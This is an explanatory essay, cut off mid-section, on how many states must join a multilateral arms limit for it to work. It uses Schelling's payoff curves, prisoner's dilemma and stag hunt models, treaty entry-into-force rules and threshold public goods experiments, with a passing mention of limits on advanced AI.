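# How many states must join: participation thresholds in multilateral arms limitation and limits on AI

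## The choice each state faces: accept an arms limit or stay outside

Multilateral arms limitation is an agreement among three or more states to cap, cut or give up some kind of weapon, such as by limiting the number of battleships in each navy or banning all nuclear tests. A pact between two states fails if either refuses, but if one of twenty states refuses, the other nineteen can go ahead without it. Each of them then has to decide whether the limit is still worth accepting. The answer usually depends on how many states are in and how many are out, and the number at which it changes is, loosely, the participation threshold. The same problem arises in climate treaties and in proposals to limit the development of advanced AI.

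States negotiating an arms treaty must settle which weapons to limit, how many, by what date, and with what inspections. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1973) observed that ratifying a nuclear treaty raises many questions until somebody has drafted it, and after that usually only one, whether to join. The paper covers yes-or-no choices of many kinds, from getting vaccinated to wearing a helmet in ice hockey. One player had told *Newsweek* that going without a helmet was foolish, but that he did it because the other players did.

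A state deciding whether to join a finished arms treaty is in something like that player's position. It can keep to the agreed limit, which is *restraint*, or it can arm. Arming includes both building new weapons and keeping weapons the treaty would require the state to scrap.

### Two states, two games

Game theory describes such a choice with payoffs. A *payoff* is a number representing how much a player values an outcome, all things considered. For a state, that includes security, money, prestige and whatever else its government cares about. A choice is *dominant* if it gives the player a higher payoff than the alternative whatever the others do. An *equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium is not necessarily a good outcome.

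The best-known case is the *prisoner's dilemma*. The payoffs below are invented for illustration. Each cell lists state A's payoff first and state B's second.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains itself | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A arms** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains itself, A gets 3 from restraint and 4 from arming. If B arms, A gets 0 from restraint and 1 from arming. Arming is better by one point either way, so it is A's dominant choice, and by the same reasoning it is B's. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to arm and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both restrained themselves. Talking does not help much, because even if the two governments agreed to restraint, each would still do better by breaking the agreement.

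Schelling explains the problem by separating the effect of a player's choice on its own payoff (the "internality") from the effect on the other player's payoff (the "externality"). In the table, when A arms, it gains one point and B loses three. Each state considers its own gain and neglects the other's larger loss.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* traces the game to Flood and Dresher, whose work on it appeared in a 1952 RAND Corporation report. The mathematician Albert Tucker came up with the story about prison sentences to make the idea accessible to an audience of psychologists.

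Suppose the other values stay the same, but arming against a restrained neighbour is worth 2 instead of 4, perhaps because the weapons are expensive and their advantage is of little use.

| Assurance game | B restrains itself | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A arms** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now prefers restraint if B restrains itself (3 against 2), but still prefers to arm if B arms (1 against 0). Neither choice is dominant any more, and there are two equilibria. When both states restrain themselves, neither has any reason to cheat. When both arm, neither will stop first, because a state that stopped alone would drop from 1 to 0. This is called the *assurance game* because each state lacks assurance about the other.

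It is also called the stag hunt, after a passage in the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. Early men hunting a deer together each understood that they had to stay at their posts, but if a hare ran within reach of one of them, he chased it without scruple and cared little that his companions lost their prey. Rousseau blamed a lack of foresight, since his hunters "did not even dream about tomorrow". In the modern version, the hunters have foresight and each prefers a share of the deer to a whole hare, so the only good reason to chase the hare is fear that someone else will.

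The two games need different remedies. In a prisoner's dilemma, Schelling argues, the players need coercion, an enforceable contract or some way of making everyone's choice conditional on everyone else's. In an assurance game, it may be enough for all the players to expect restraint from the others, and communication alone might create that expectation if the choice is still open. If everybody is already arming, the problem is harder because enough of them have to switch together. Either way, nobody needs to police the result afterwards, which is a very large advantage for sovereign states.

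### Which of the two games arms limitation resembles

It matters a great deal which game states face, but the tables cannot settle this because they differ in a single payoff that no one can observe directly. Research on climate policy gives one reason to expect the assurance game, also called a stag hunt. *Minimum participation requirements and the role of co-benefits in international climate policy* (Brumme and Rübbelke, 2023) classifies environmental problems by the game they produce. The problem is a prisoner's dilemma when each country is small and its own benefit from cutting emissions never covers the cost. A stag hunt fits better when the problem can be solved only if some minimum number of countries take part.

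Suppose a cut in emissions costs the country that makes it C and brings a benefit of B to each of two countries, where B is less than C but 2B is more than C. If each cut helps by itself, a country that cuts loses C and gains only B from its own cut, whatever the other does. So neither cuts, although each would have gained 2B − C if both had, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Brumme and Rübbelke instead assume that one cut alone achieves nothing. A country that cuts alone then gets −C, a country that does not cut gets 0, and two that cut together get 2B − C each, so each does best to cut if the other does. The cost of a cut and the benefit of two are unchanged, but a country can no longer benefit from the other's cut without making its own.

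The argument seems to carry over to weapons only in part. A country that keeps polluting while others cut does not gain power over them, but a state that arms while its rivals disarm may, and the gain can be greatest when every other state has complied. A need for many participants removes the temptation to arm if superiority is worth little (the 2 in the second table), but not if it is worth a lot (the 4 in the first). The value of superiority presumably varies with the weapon and the state, so under the same treaty some governments could face a prisoner's dilemma and others an assurance game.

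The choice may also depend on whether states can see each other's weapons. Schelling notes in a footnote that a person may want to carry a weapon only if everybody else does, and asks whether the same is true of nations and nuclear weapons. Players in the assurance game have this preference. He adds that the risks of being armed depend on whether the weapon is visible, so concealment could change the payoffs and turn the game back into a prisoner's dilemma. On this view, reliable weapons checks could help even where nobody can prohibit the weapons.

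*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, an article from 1983, argues that both games are usually inadequate models of the problem they are meant to explain, and calls for better models of how states enforce agreements when no authority stands above them. This criticism partly applies to the tables above, in which each state moves once without seeing what the other does. Real governments watch one another for years and can reverse their decisions. The games still support a more modest point, that a state's willingness to restrain itself may depend on what others do, and that when it does, a good outcome and a bad one can both be stable.

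### Why "the other side" stops making sense

Schelling starts his analysis from the point that "the other" equals "all others" only when there are two players. With more players, "if the other side restrains itself" has many possible meanings, because some of the others may join while the rest stay out.

When eight states are deciding whether to join a treaty, each faces seven others, which can split between joining and staying out in 2⁷ = 128 ways. In principle, a government could view each split differently. Schelling simplifies the problem by assuming that the states are alike and that only the number on each side matters. This leaves eight cases, from no other state joining to all seven joining. The two columns of the tables above correspond to the first and last of these cases, and a two-player game omits the six in between.

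A state might prefer to arm however many of the other seven join, which is the natural extension of the prisoner's dilemma. Or it might prefer to arm when two others have joined and to restrain itself when six have, with its preference changing at some number in between. Unlike in the two-player case, five of the eight might restrain themselves and all be better off than with no limit, while the three outsiders do better still because they enjoy the safety the five create without limiting their own arms. This is called *free riding*. An agreement among eight states may survive some free riding, which would wreck an agreement between two.

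The analysis therefore centers on how many states join. Counting every state equally is a simplification, and a fairly drastic one for weapons, because a treaty signed by every small state but not by the largest military power is hardly "nearly complete". Schelling partly corrects this by counting a state as two if it affects the others twice as strongly and is affected twice as strongly by their choices.

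### What joining means in law

Joining a treaty has several legal stages, and a state can take years to move from one to the next, although the games treat joining as a single act. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the rules for these stages.

A state usually begins with *signature*. A signature that is subject to ratification does not bind the state to the treaty's terms, but it does oblige the state to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until the state makes clear that it does not intend to join. The state later consents to be bound through *ratification*. The interval gives a government time to seek approval at home and pass any necessary laws, as the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* explains. A state that did not sign can usually join by *accession*, which has the same legal effect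 as ratification.

Even then, the treaty binds no state until it *enters into force*, and its text normally specifies when that happens. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection, treaties among many states commonly require consent from a fixed number of states, and some require that a certain category of states be among them. If the text has no such provision and the negotiating states have not agreed on another rule, all of them must consent.

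A state that has consented to a treaty and for which the treaty is in force is a *party*, and must perform the treaty in good faith. Every other state is a *non-party* (the United Nations convention uses the term "third State"). A treaty creates no obligations for a non-party without its consent, which makes free riding lawful. People often use "signatory" to mean a party, but the legal publisher Irwin Law calls this misleading in its dictionary, since a signatory may never ratify.

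A state can also accept a treaty partially or conditionally. Unless the treaty rules it out, a state may ratify with a *reservation*, a statement that excludes or alters certain provisions as they apply to that state, provided the reservation is compatible with the treaty's object and purpose. A state that ratifies early consents conditionally, since it does not take on the full obligations until enough others have consented too. In the meantime it must not undermine the treaty, though that duty lapses if entry into force is unduly delayed. Conditional consent is attractive to a government in an assurance game because it can commit itself with little risk of being the only one to disarm.

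Climate treaties have taken very different lengths of time to enter into force. The Paris Agreement needed 55 countries that together produced at least 55% of global greenhouse gas emissions, and it met that threshold within a year of its adoption in 2015. The second period of the earlier Kyoto Protocol, meant to run from 2013 to 2020, needed 144 ratifications. It entered into force on 31 December 2020, a few hours before it was due to end, as Brumme and Rübbelke recount.

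### Five numbers that all go by the name of "threshold"

Writers on treaties use "threshold" to mean at least five different things, and an argument that is sound for one meaning can be wrong for another.

- The *viable number*, written k, is the smallest number of restrained states that are better off than if nobody restrained itself.
- The *tipping number* is the number of restrained states beyond which each remaining state prefers to join them.
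- The *required number*, written m, is the number of participants at which a limit starts to deliver its benefit.
- An *individual threshold* is the number of other participants that one particular state needs to see before it prefers to join.
- The *entry-into-force number* is the number or list of ratifications that a treaty's text requires before it binds anyone.

Negotiators choose only the entry-into-force number. The other thresholds depend on what weapons do and what governments want, and negotiators have to estimate them, often badly. Suppose that among eight states the viable number is three and the tipping number is six, and that the drafters, who know neither, set the entry-into-force number at four. If four states ratify, the treaty enters into force and every member is better off than with no limit, but each would do better still by leaving. If six joined, the other two would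 want to follow, and the limit could last without enforcement. The drafters would prefer six members, but no authority can compel even a fifth state to join. Under what conditions does a limit among many states reach its tipping number?

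## Schelling's payoff curves and the two numbers they reveal

Whether a limit among many states can reach its tipping number depends on how the payoffs to restraint and to arming change as more states join. Schelling plotted both payoffs on one diagram in his 1973 paper and returned to it in *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* (1978). He labels the two choices Left and Right. For an arms limit, Left is arming and Right is restraint.

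### How to read the diagram

Schelling plots one state's payoff on the vertical axis against the number of other states that restrain themselves, which runs from none to all along the horizontal axis. One curve shows the state's payoff if it arms, and the other shows its payoff if it restrains itself. Because Schelling assumes that all the states are alike, the same two curves apply to each of them. A state's best choice is the one whose curve is higher for the number of others currently restraining themselves.

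The left end of the arming curve is the payoff each state gets when no state restrains itself. Schelling sets this payoff at zero, so any payoff above zero is better than having no limit.

Readers of the diagram can easily miscount by one. If five states restrain themselves, each of them sees four others doing so, while an outsider sees five. Members and outsiders are therefore at different points on the axis.

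Schelling uses the curves to extend the prisoner's dilemma to many players. His definition has four parts, which for an arms limit come to this:

1. All the states face the same yes-or-no choice and have the same payoffs.
2. Arming is every state's dominant choice.
3. Whichever choice a state makes, it is better off the more of the others restrain themselves.
4. There is some number k, greater than one, such that k or more restrained states are better off than if every state armed, while any smaller group is not.

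On the diagram, the second part means the arming curve is above the restraint curve everywhere. The third means neither curve falls as the count rises. The fourth means the restraint curve starts below zero and rises above it.

The viable number is k. If k equals the total number of states, only an agreement among all of them is worth signing. If k is smaller, k states can benefit from an agreement among themselves, though the free riders will benefit more and the members may well resent that.

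### Where the curves cross

In the many-player prisoner's dilemma, the payoff curves for arming and restraint never meet. Schelling then lets them cross, so that arming is better when few other states show restraint and restraint is better when many do, which gives an assurance game.

Suppose, for illustration, that when x other states restrain themselves, the payoff from arming is 2x and the payoff from restraint is 3x − 6. The 6 might represent the security a state gives up by limiting its own forces. Each additional state that restrains itself adds 3 to the payoff from restraint but only 2 to the payoff from arming, perhaps because a lightly armed state has more to fear from each armed neighbour.

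| Other states restrained (x) | Arming pays 2x | Restraint pays 3x − 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 |
| 1 | 2 | −3 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 |
| 5 | 10 | 9 |
| 6 | 12 | 12 |
| 7 | 14 | 15 |
| 8 | 16 | 18 |
| 9 | 18 | 21 |
| 10 | 20 | 24 |

A state that restrains itself alone gets −6, while every other state gains 2 from its sacrifice. Two restrained states each see one other and get −3. Three each see two others and get 0, so they break even. A fourth member brings each of them 3, which makes four the viable number. (Schelling is relaxed about the difference between breaking even and gaining, and marks k where the restraint curve crosses zero.)

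The curves cross at x = 6, where both choices have a payoff of 12. A state prefers to arm if fewer than six others restrain themselves and prefers restraint if more than six do, so the tipping number is six.

Now suppose that five of the eleven states have formed a group. Each member gets 6, which is better than the 0 it would get with no limit. But a member would get 8 if it left and armed while the other four stayed restrained, and an outsider's payoff would fall from 10 to 9 if it joined. In a group of eight, both incentives reverse. A member's payoff would fall from 15 to 14 if it left, and an outsider's would rise from 16 to 18 if it joined.

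The viable number comes from comparing restraint with having no limit, and the tipping number from comparing restraint with arming while everyone else's choices stay the same. Kaminski (2015), in *Schelling Games, Kuran Dominos and Electoral Coalitions*, notes that the gap between the payoffs from restraint and arming is enough to find the equilibria. In the illustration, that gap is x − 6. The gap alone is not enough to find the viable number, which depends on the payoffs themselves. A government could therefore know exactly when its rivals would be willing to join without knowing whether a smaller group was worth forming.

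Eleven states with these payoffs have two equilibria, one in which all of them restrain themselves and one in which all of them arm. No state can gain by switching alone in either one. When the ten others restrain themselves, a state gets 24 from restraint and 20 from arming, and when the ten others arm, it gets −6 from restraint and 0 from arming. Both equilibria are stable in Kaminski's sense, meaning that after a small departure the states' own incentives lead them back. Because he treats the population as continuous, he also counts the point where the curves cross as an equilibrium. It is not stable, because slightly more restraint makes restraint the better choice for every state, and slightly less makes arming better.

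If all eleven states are arming, at least seven have to switch together to bring the rest along. With six, the outsiders would be indifferent between joining and staying out, and the members would still gain by leaving. With seven, each of the other four gets 15 by joining and 14 by staying out, and after one of them joins, no member gains by leaving. Heal and Kunreuther study this kind of group in *Social Reinforcement*, the smallest "tipping set" that can move everybody from a worse equilibrium to a better one.

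Four states would be easier to assemble than seven, but they would need some way to hold every member to its promise for as long as the limit lasted, whereas seven would need to coordinate only once. Schelling argues that enforcement remains a problem even when a good equilibrium exists, because any group too small to reach it still faces something very like a prisoner's dilemma.

### The same payoffs with fewer states

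With five of the eleven states gone and the payoffs unchanged, each of the remaining six has only five others, too few to reach the point where the curves cross. Arming is then better for each state however many of the others restrain themselves. If all six restrain themselves, each gets 9 and could get 10 by arming. If all six arm, each gets 0. This case meets all four parts of the definition of the many-player prisoner's dilemma, and the viable number is still four.

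Schelling concludes that the dilemma is merely a "truncated dual equilibrium", an assurance game without enough players to get past the crossing point. With still fewer players, even the dilemma disappears. Three states with these payoffs would each get 0 from universal restraint, so they would have no reason to want a limit. On this account, two arms races whose governments want the same things can still be different games because the number of states differs, and a government that would cheat on a limit among six states would keep to it among eleven.

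Schelling says that a coalition can be "too large" in the sense that, if it exceeds k by too much, the states left outside gain nothing by organising. In the six-state case, if four states commit themselves to restraint, the other two get 8 each by staying armed but would get 9 each if they both joined. They therefore have a reason to make their own pact, although each would be tempted to break it. If five states commit themselves, the sixth gets 10 outside and 9 inside, so it has no reason to join. This result depends on the members staying committed whatever the outsiders do, which would be hard for a government.

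Adding states does not always produce a second equilibrium because, as Schelling warns, the curves may run parallel or spread apart and so never cross. *Multilateral Arms Races* (Zagare 2021) gives an example with three states. Each state that stops arming creates 2 units of benefit, such as lower tension, which all three share equally whether or not they have stopped. The state gives up 1 unit by stopping and gets back two-thirds, so it loses a third of a unit whatever the others do. The curves are therefore parallel, a third of a unit apart. With ten states, by the same formula, each would get back only a fifth of a unit and lose four-fifths. The viable number in the three-state race is two, but this kind of race has no tipping number at any size.

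Much depends on whether each additional restrained state helps the restrained more than it helps the armed. If the main drawback of restraint is exposure to armed neighbours, the curves could well converge, because each neighbour that disarms removes part of the danger. If the main attraction of arming is superiority, they could spread apart, because superiority is worth more when more of the other states have disarmed. Schelling's example of spreading curves is a whaler outside a catch limit, who catches more whales the more the others hold back. The same weapon probably offers some governments safety and others superiority, so the slopes are hard to judge with confidence in any real case.

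Paying outsiders to join may enlarge a viable group even if the curves never cross. In Zagare's example, if two states stop arming, they get 1/3 of a unit each and the third state gets 4/3, for a total of 2. If all three stop, the total is 3. The two could therefore offer the third state 5/3 to join and still have 2/3 each, twice what they had before. Zagare takes this argument from an earlier theorist, Schofield, who holds that any group that can profit from its own restraint and redistribute the gains can keep growing this way until it includes everyone.

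Zagare sees something similar in the naval conferences of the 1920s. At Washington in 1921, the United States and Britain quickly agreed on a plan to stop building capital ships for ten years and fix the American, British and Japanese fleets at a ratio of 5:5:3. Japan held out for 10:10:7, but accepted the lower ratio after the other two let it scrap an older battleship instead of the *Mutsu* and promised not to fortify their bases in parts of the Pacific. At Geneva in 1927, the same three powers tried to extend the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The talks failed because the United States and Britain could not agree on what parity between them meant, which left no agreed core for Japan to join.

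The parallel is suggestive, but it involves only three navies, while Schelling's diagram is meant for many players. The diagram also takes the terms of the treaty as fixed, and the concessions to Japan changed them. Zagare himself calls the conditions for ending a multilateral arms race "generally quite restrictive".

### Counting the restrained, their share, or those still armed

Schelling's claim about truncation assumes that taking away five states leaves the payoffs at each count unchanged, as if only the number of restrained states mattered and not how many others were still arming. If n is the total number of states, Schelling asks whether the relevant quantity is k, the share k/n, or the number left outside, n − k. These are equivalent when n is fixed but not when it varies, and he insists that the right choice depends on the situation and is not a matter of definition.

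Schelling gives two extreme cases. In the first, shipowners want a lighthouse, which is worth the same to each of them however many others use it. They need enough contributors to spread the cost, and the number of free riders makes no difference, so k is what matters. In the second, whalers face a ration on their catch, and what matters is how many ignore it. If enough of them do, those who keep to the ration can't benefit from their restraint, however many of them there are.

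In Schelling's harbour example, congestion sets in when more than 40 ships operate at once, and owners who join a scheme operate only a third of the time. If there are 100 owners, 90 have to join to prevent congestion, which puts 30 of their ships in the harbour alongside the other ten owners' ships, 40 in all. If there are 120 owners, all of them have to join, so adding 20 owners raises the number needed by 30.

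The choice matters just as much for the invented arms payoffs. Suppose someone had measured them among eleven states and wanted to know what would happen among six or twenty. The table shows, under each of the three assumptions, how many other states must be restrained for a state to be indifferent between restraint and arming.

| What the payoffs depend on | 6 states | 11 states | 20 states |
|---|---|---|---|
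| Number of others restrained | 6 (impossible, as there are only 5 others) | 6 | 6 |
| Share of others restrained | 3 | 6 | 11.4 |
| Number of others armed | 1 | 6 | 15 |

All three assumptions fit the eleven-state case perfectly, so evidence from one group of states could not distinguish between them. If the number of restrained states is what counts, a small group remains in a prisoner's dilemma and more states would help. If the number still armed is what counts, a small group has the easier task and every additional state makes it harder.

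Zagare's arms race is an example where the share of states that join matters. A group gains from its own restraint only if it has more than n/r members, where n is the number of states and r is the benefit that one state's restraint creates divided by the loss to that state. Since r is 2 in his example, the group must include more than half of the states, such as two out of three or 51 out of 100. One would expect this if the main benefit of restraint is something diffuse that all states share, like lower tension.

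The danger from the weapons themselves looks more like the whaling case. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most states have given up the right to acquire nuclear weapons. Only five states are outside the treaty, according to Lee and Nacht (2020) in *Challenges to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, so its membership is nearly complete. Yet nine states have nuclear weapons, according to the article *Durable institution under fire?*. Five of them are inside the treaty, which recognises them as nuclear powers, and four are outside. A state worried about nuclear attack presumably cares about those nine, and another unarmed member would do little to reassure it.

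Even n − k is only an approximation, because it treats all armed states alike. Pakistan's weapons presumably matter more to India than those of a distant power with which it has no quarrel. Some parts of an arms limit do resemble the lighthouse. For example, each member pays less for a shared inspectorate when more members contribute, although more members may also mean more sites to inspect. But security is usually the larger part of the decision, and there the number and identity of the states still armed seem a better guide than the number of members. That makes it less likely that a limit could be made to work simply by inviting more states to join.

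### What hidden weapons do to the game

In his footnote on nations and nuclear weapons, Schelling applies the crossing curves to weapons that everyone can see. He sees two possible effects if the weapons are hidden.

When governments cannot see each other's weapons, a government no longer knows how many others are restraining themselves, and so does not know where it is on its payoff curve. With the payoffs in the illustration, restraint beats arming by x − 6, where x is the number of others that restrain themselves. A government that cared only about its average payoff would therefore restrain itself if it expected more than six of the ten others, on average, to do the same. Both equilibria still exist, but the better one, in which all restrain themselves, now depends on what governments believe about each other's hidden weapons.

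Schelling thinks the other effect, that concealment changes the payoffs, is more likely. Suppose that a state that arms openly suffers a penalty, through sanctions or a rival's response, and that the payoff of 2x already includes this penalty. Suppose also that arming secretly avoids 5 units of the penalty, and so yields 2x + 5. When all ten others restrain themselves, a state now gets 25 by arming secretly and 24 by restraint. Secret arming is better however many others restrain themselves, and the eleven states are back in a prisoner's dilemma. Avoiding any more than 4 units of the penalty would have the same result. Reliable inspections would restore the penalty.

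Hidden weapons also create an option that the diagram has no room for. Lee and Nacht describe three choices that governments have actually made about the Non-Proliferation Treaty: to join and comply, to stay outside and build nuclear weapons, or to join and build them secretly. They put North Korea before its withdrawal in the last group, along with Iran before its nuclear agreement with the major powers. A secret builder enjoys the benefits of membership and works towards a weapon as well, unless somebody finds out. Meanwhile, the other members count it as restrained. They may believe that eight states are keeping to the limit when only six are, and in the illustration that is enough to make restraint the wrong choice. (Schelling looks briefly at three-way choices, but not at one that passes for another.)

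### Where arms limitation departs from the assumptions

Schelling treats the players as identical and counts only how many make each choice. He also assumes that the order in which they choose does not matter and that they can see and respond to one another's choices without serious misperception.

Arms limitation breaks the assumption that players are identical. Lee and Nacht argue that giving up nuclear weapons costs a state more if it has powerful military rivals, because it must then spend more on conventional forces to deter them. Such a state's restraint curve would be lower than its neighbours', and it would need to see more of the others join before it did. Schelling later relaxes the assumption by giving players graduated preferences, so one state's decision can set off another's. When one state has far more weapons than the rest, it also matters which states join, not just how many.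 Schelling's remedy is to count that state as several, but this works only if it is as sensitive to the others' choices as it is influential. Such a powerful state may be hard to threaten and therefore have little to gain from its neighbours' restraint. Secrecy undermines the assumption that choices are visible, though how badly depends on the weapon, since a battleship is much harder to hide than a laboratory.

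Schelling also assumes that payoffs depend only on what the players choose, not on how they came to choose it, though he doubts this. A hockey player who wears a helmet voluntarily may look timid, but nobody thinks a baseball player is timid for wearing the batting helmet his league requires. Similarly, a leader who scraps weapons under a treaty that also binds the country's rivals may look less weak at home than one who scraps them alone. If so, payoffs estimated from unilateral disarmament would understate the payoff from joining a treaty.

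Near the end of the paper, Schelling adds that "equilibrium" should read "potential equilibrium" throughout. His analysis leaves out the order and timing of the choices, whether players can reverse them, what they know about one another, how they bargain, and what custom leads them to expect. With the same payoff curves, the eleven states in the illustration could end up with 24 each or with nothing.

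## The many-player stag hunt and how confident a state must be in the others

When a limit has one equilibrium in which every state restrains itself and another in which every state arms, a government's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. Schelling's curves show how many others must restrain themselves, but a government usually has to decide before it knows how many will. The many-player stag hunt with a fixed required number can be used to calculate how confident the government must be that enough others will restrain themselves.

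### Benefits for members only, and benefits for everyone

Suppose that n states decide at the same time whether to join a limit. Each state that joins gives up c. If at least m states join, the limit succeeds, and success is worth b, which is more than c. If fewer than m join, those that joined lose c and gain nothing. In a *members-only game*, only the states that joined receive b when the limit succeeds, while in a *shared-benefit game* every state does.

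The payoffs below are invented for illustration. There are eight states, six must join, success is worth 10 and joining costs 5.

| Other states that join | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out, members-only | Payoff from staying out, shared benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or fewer | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 or 7 | 5 | 0 | 10 |

In the members-only game, a state does best to join if it expects at least five others to join, and no state gains by staying out once the limit works. In equilibrium, either all eight states join or none do.

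In the shared-benefit game, a state gains by joining only if exactly five others join. With six members, each is pivotal, because if it left, the limit would fail and its payoff would drop from 5 to 0. Each of the two outsiders gets 10 and would get 5 by joining. Six members is therefore an equilibrium, and so is none, because a state that joined alone would lose 5. Eight members is not an equilibrium, since any of them would gain by leaving. *Experimental investigations of binary threshold public good games* (Spiller and Bolle, 2017) gives the general result that for any required number m above one, there are equilibria with exactly m contributors and one with no contributors. With eight states and m = 6, there are 28 possible sets of six, and every state would rather be one of the two left out.

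If all n states must join, the two games are identical, because a successful limit has no outsiders.

*Cooperative dilemmas with binary actions and multiple players* (Peña and Nöldeke, 2023) classifies such games by two motives for not cooperating. Fear is the reluctance to cooperate when too few others do, and greed is the temptation to exploit others who cooperate. A stag hunt has only fear, while a prisoner's dilemma has both. By this test, the members-only game is a true stag hunt. In the shared-benefit game, fear applies when there are fewer than five other members, greed applies when there are more than five, and neither applies at exactly five.

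### Which version fits an arms limit

Outsiders can usually free ride on an arms limit, because they too face fewer weapons. Some benefits can go to members alone, such as inspection reports or a promise of help if attacked, and a treaty could include more of these. But the main benefit is usually a smaller threat, and the shared-benefit game seems to fit that better.

Even the shared-benefit game leaves out the military lead that an outsider may gain by arming. Suppose this lead is worth 6 whenever at least five other states are restrained, whether or not the limit has succeeded. A pivotal member that gets 5 by staying would now get 6 by leaving, because the other five members would still be restrained. The equilibrium with six members disappears, arming becomes dominant, and the eight states are in a prisoner's dilemma.

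The lead has this effect only if it lasts. If the five remaining members noticed the departure quickly and could rearm just as fast, the lead might be worth 2 instead of 6, and the pivotal member would stay. Limits on weapons that take years to build may therefore be closer to a stag hunt than limits on weapons a state can produce quickly.

### When members add to the benefit

In the games above, a seventh member adds no benefit. *Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in N-person stag hunt dilemmas* (Pacheco, Santos and colleagues, 2008) describes a game in which, once there are enough members, the benefit grows with each one who joins. One of its examples is hunting in Etosha National Park in Namibia, where some lionesses drive prey towards others lying in wait. Two lionesses are too few, three can succeed, and four do better.

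In their model, each cooperator pays c. If k players in a group of n cooperate and k is at least m, every player receives an equal share of the total contribution multiplied by a factor F, which is kFc/n. Cooperators therefore net kFc/n − c. If k is less than m, cooperators lose c and the others get nothing.

In a group of ten with m = 5, c = 1 and F = 8, a player gets 5 × 8/10 − 1 = 3 by cooperating if four others do, and nothing by holding back. But if six others cooperate, the player gets 4.6 by cooperating and 4.8 by holding back, because beyond the required number each contribution of 1 returns only 0.8 to the player who makes it. If F is 12, each contribution returns 1.2, so cooperating is worthwhile for every player once four others do.

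Pacheco and colleagues do not have players calculate any of this. Their model draws groups at random from a very large population, and whichever behaviour earns more on average spreads. The outcome depends on F:

- If F is too low, cooperation dies out.
- If F is higher but still below n, cooperation dies out when it starts below a certain share of the population. Above that share, the population settles at a stable mixture of cooperators and free riders.
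- If F is above n, the population ends up with everyone cooperating or nobody, depending on where it started.

The mixture is the evolutionary counterpart of an equilibrium with exactly m contributors. The simplest case is "three in a boat, two must row", in which each person rows if only one of the others does and rests if both do.

The results change in small populations. With groups of ten, m = 5 and F = 12, cooperation has an advantage in a population of 20 only when about half the population already cooperates. A population of 40 behaves much like a very large one. If the group is the entire population, cooperators do worse than defectors whatever the values of F and m, because everyone receives the same share but only cooperators contribute.

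This result could be bad news for treaties, since the states bargaining over one may be the only ones that matter. It follows from the model's assumption that players copy others who are doing better than themselves. A pivotal cooperator does worse than the free riders in its group, even though it would do worse still if it stopped cooperating. The pessimistic result therefore applies to governments that care mainly about their position relative to rivals, as some probably do, at least about weapons.

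### How much confidence is enough

In the members-only game, a state has reason to join if the chance of success, given that it joins, is at least c/b. Suppose, again for illustration, that c is half of b, so the state needs at least an even chance of success. Suppose also that each other state joins independently with probability p.

With two states, the probability p that any one other state joins must be at least 0.50. If there are eight states and all must join, the seven others all join with probability p⁷, which reaches one half only when p is about 0.91. If six of the eight are enough, the state needs at least five of the seven others to join, and a p of about 0.64 is sufficient.

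| Number of states | Required number | Lowest p at which joining pays |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.36 |
| 8 | 5 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 6 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.77 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.91 |

A government might think each of its seven neighbours is 80% likely to join, which is a lot of trust by the standards of arms control. If all eight states must join, it should still stay out, because the chance that all seven neighbours join is only 21%. If six of the eight are enough, the chance that enough of them join is 85%.

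In the shared-benefit game, by contrast, a state gains from joining only if it is pivotal, so the chance that exactly m − 1 others join must be at least c/b, a condition that Spiller and Bolle also derive. When six of eight states must join, the chance that exactly five of the other seven do so peaks at about 0.32, when p is 5/7. If a state gives up half as much by joining as it gains from success, no value of p makes joining worthwhile. If it gives up a quarter as much, p has to be between about 0.59 and 0.82. Below that range the state expects the limit to fail, and above it the state expects the others to manage without it. Equilibria with exactly six members still exist, but the states have to know which six will join.

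### When states' decisions depend on one another

Independence is a strong assumption, because governments read the same news, belong to the same alliances and watch the same great powers. At the other extreme, the seven other states either all join, with probability p, or all stay out. The chance of success in the members-only game is then p for any required number above one, and a p of 0.50 is enough in every row of the table.

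Linking the decisions helps most where the requirement is strictest. At p = 0.8, it raises the chance that all eight states join from 21% to 80%. But it slightly lowers the chance of getting at least six, from 85% to 80%, because independent states can make up for one or two refusals, while linked states either all join or all refuse. If only four states are required, a state needs more confidence in the others when decisions are linked (0.50) than when they are independent (0.36). A treaty that needs every state therefore benefits from anything that makes governments act as a bloc, while one that can succeed without some of them may be safer if they decide separately.

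The independent calculation also treats p as fixed, although each of the other states is making the same calculation and its willingness to join depends on what it expects the rest to do. If all eight must join and every government believes p is 0.95, all of them will join, and if every government believes it is 0.85, none will. Their estimate of p therefore turns out to be too low in the first case and too high in the second.

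### Large groups and pairs in the laboratory

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports the best-known experiment on this problem. Groups of 14 to 16 people played ten rounds without talking. In each round, each player chose a number from 1 to 7 and earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number chosen in the group, minus 10 cents times the player's own number. Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1. A player who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned 10 cents.

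The game has seven equilibria, one for each number, and the best of them is also the riskiest, according to a MobLab teaching note. If the only choices were 1 and 7, the odds would match those in the table above, because choosing 7 is worthwhile only if there is at least an even chance that everyone else does too. A player would need 50% confidence in the other player in a pair, and about 95% confidence in each of the 14 others in a group of 15.

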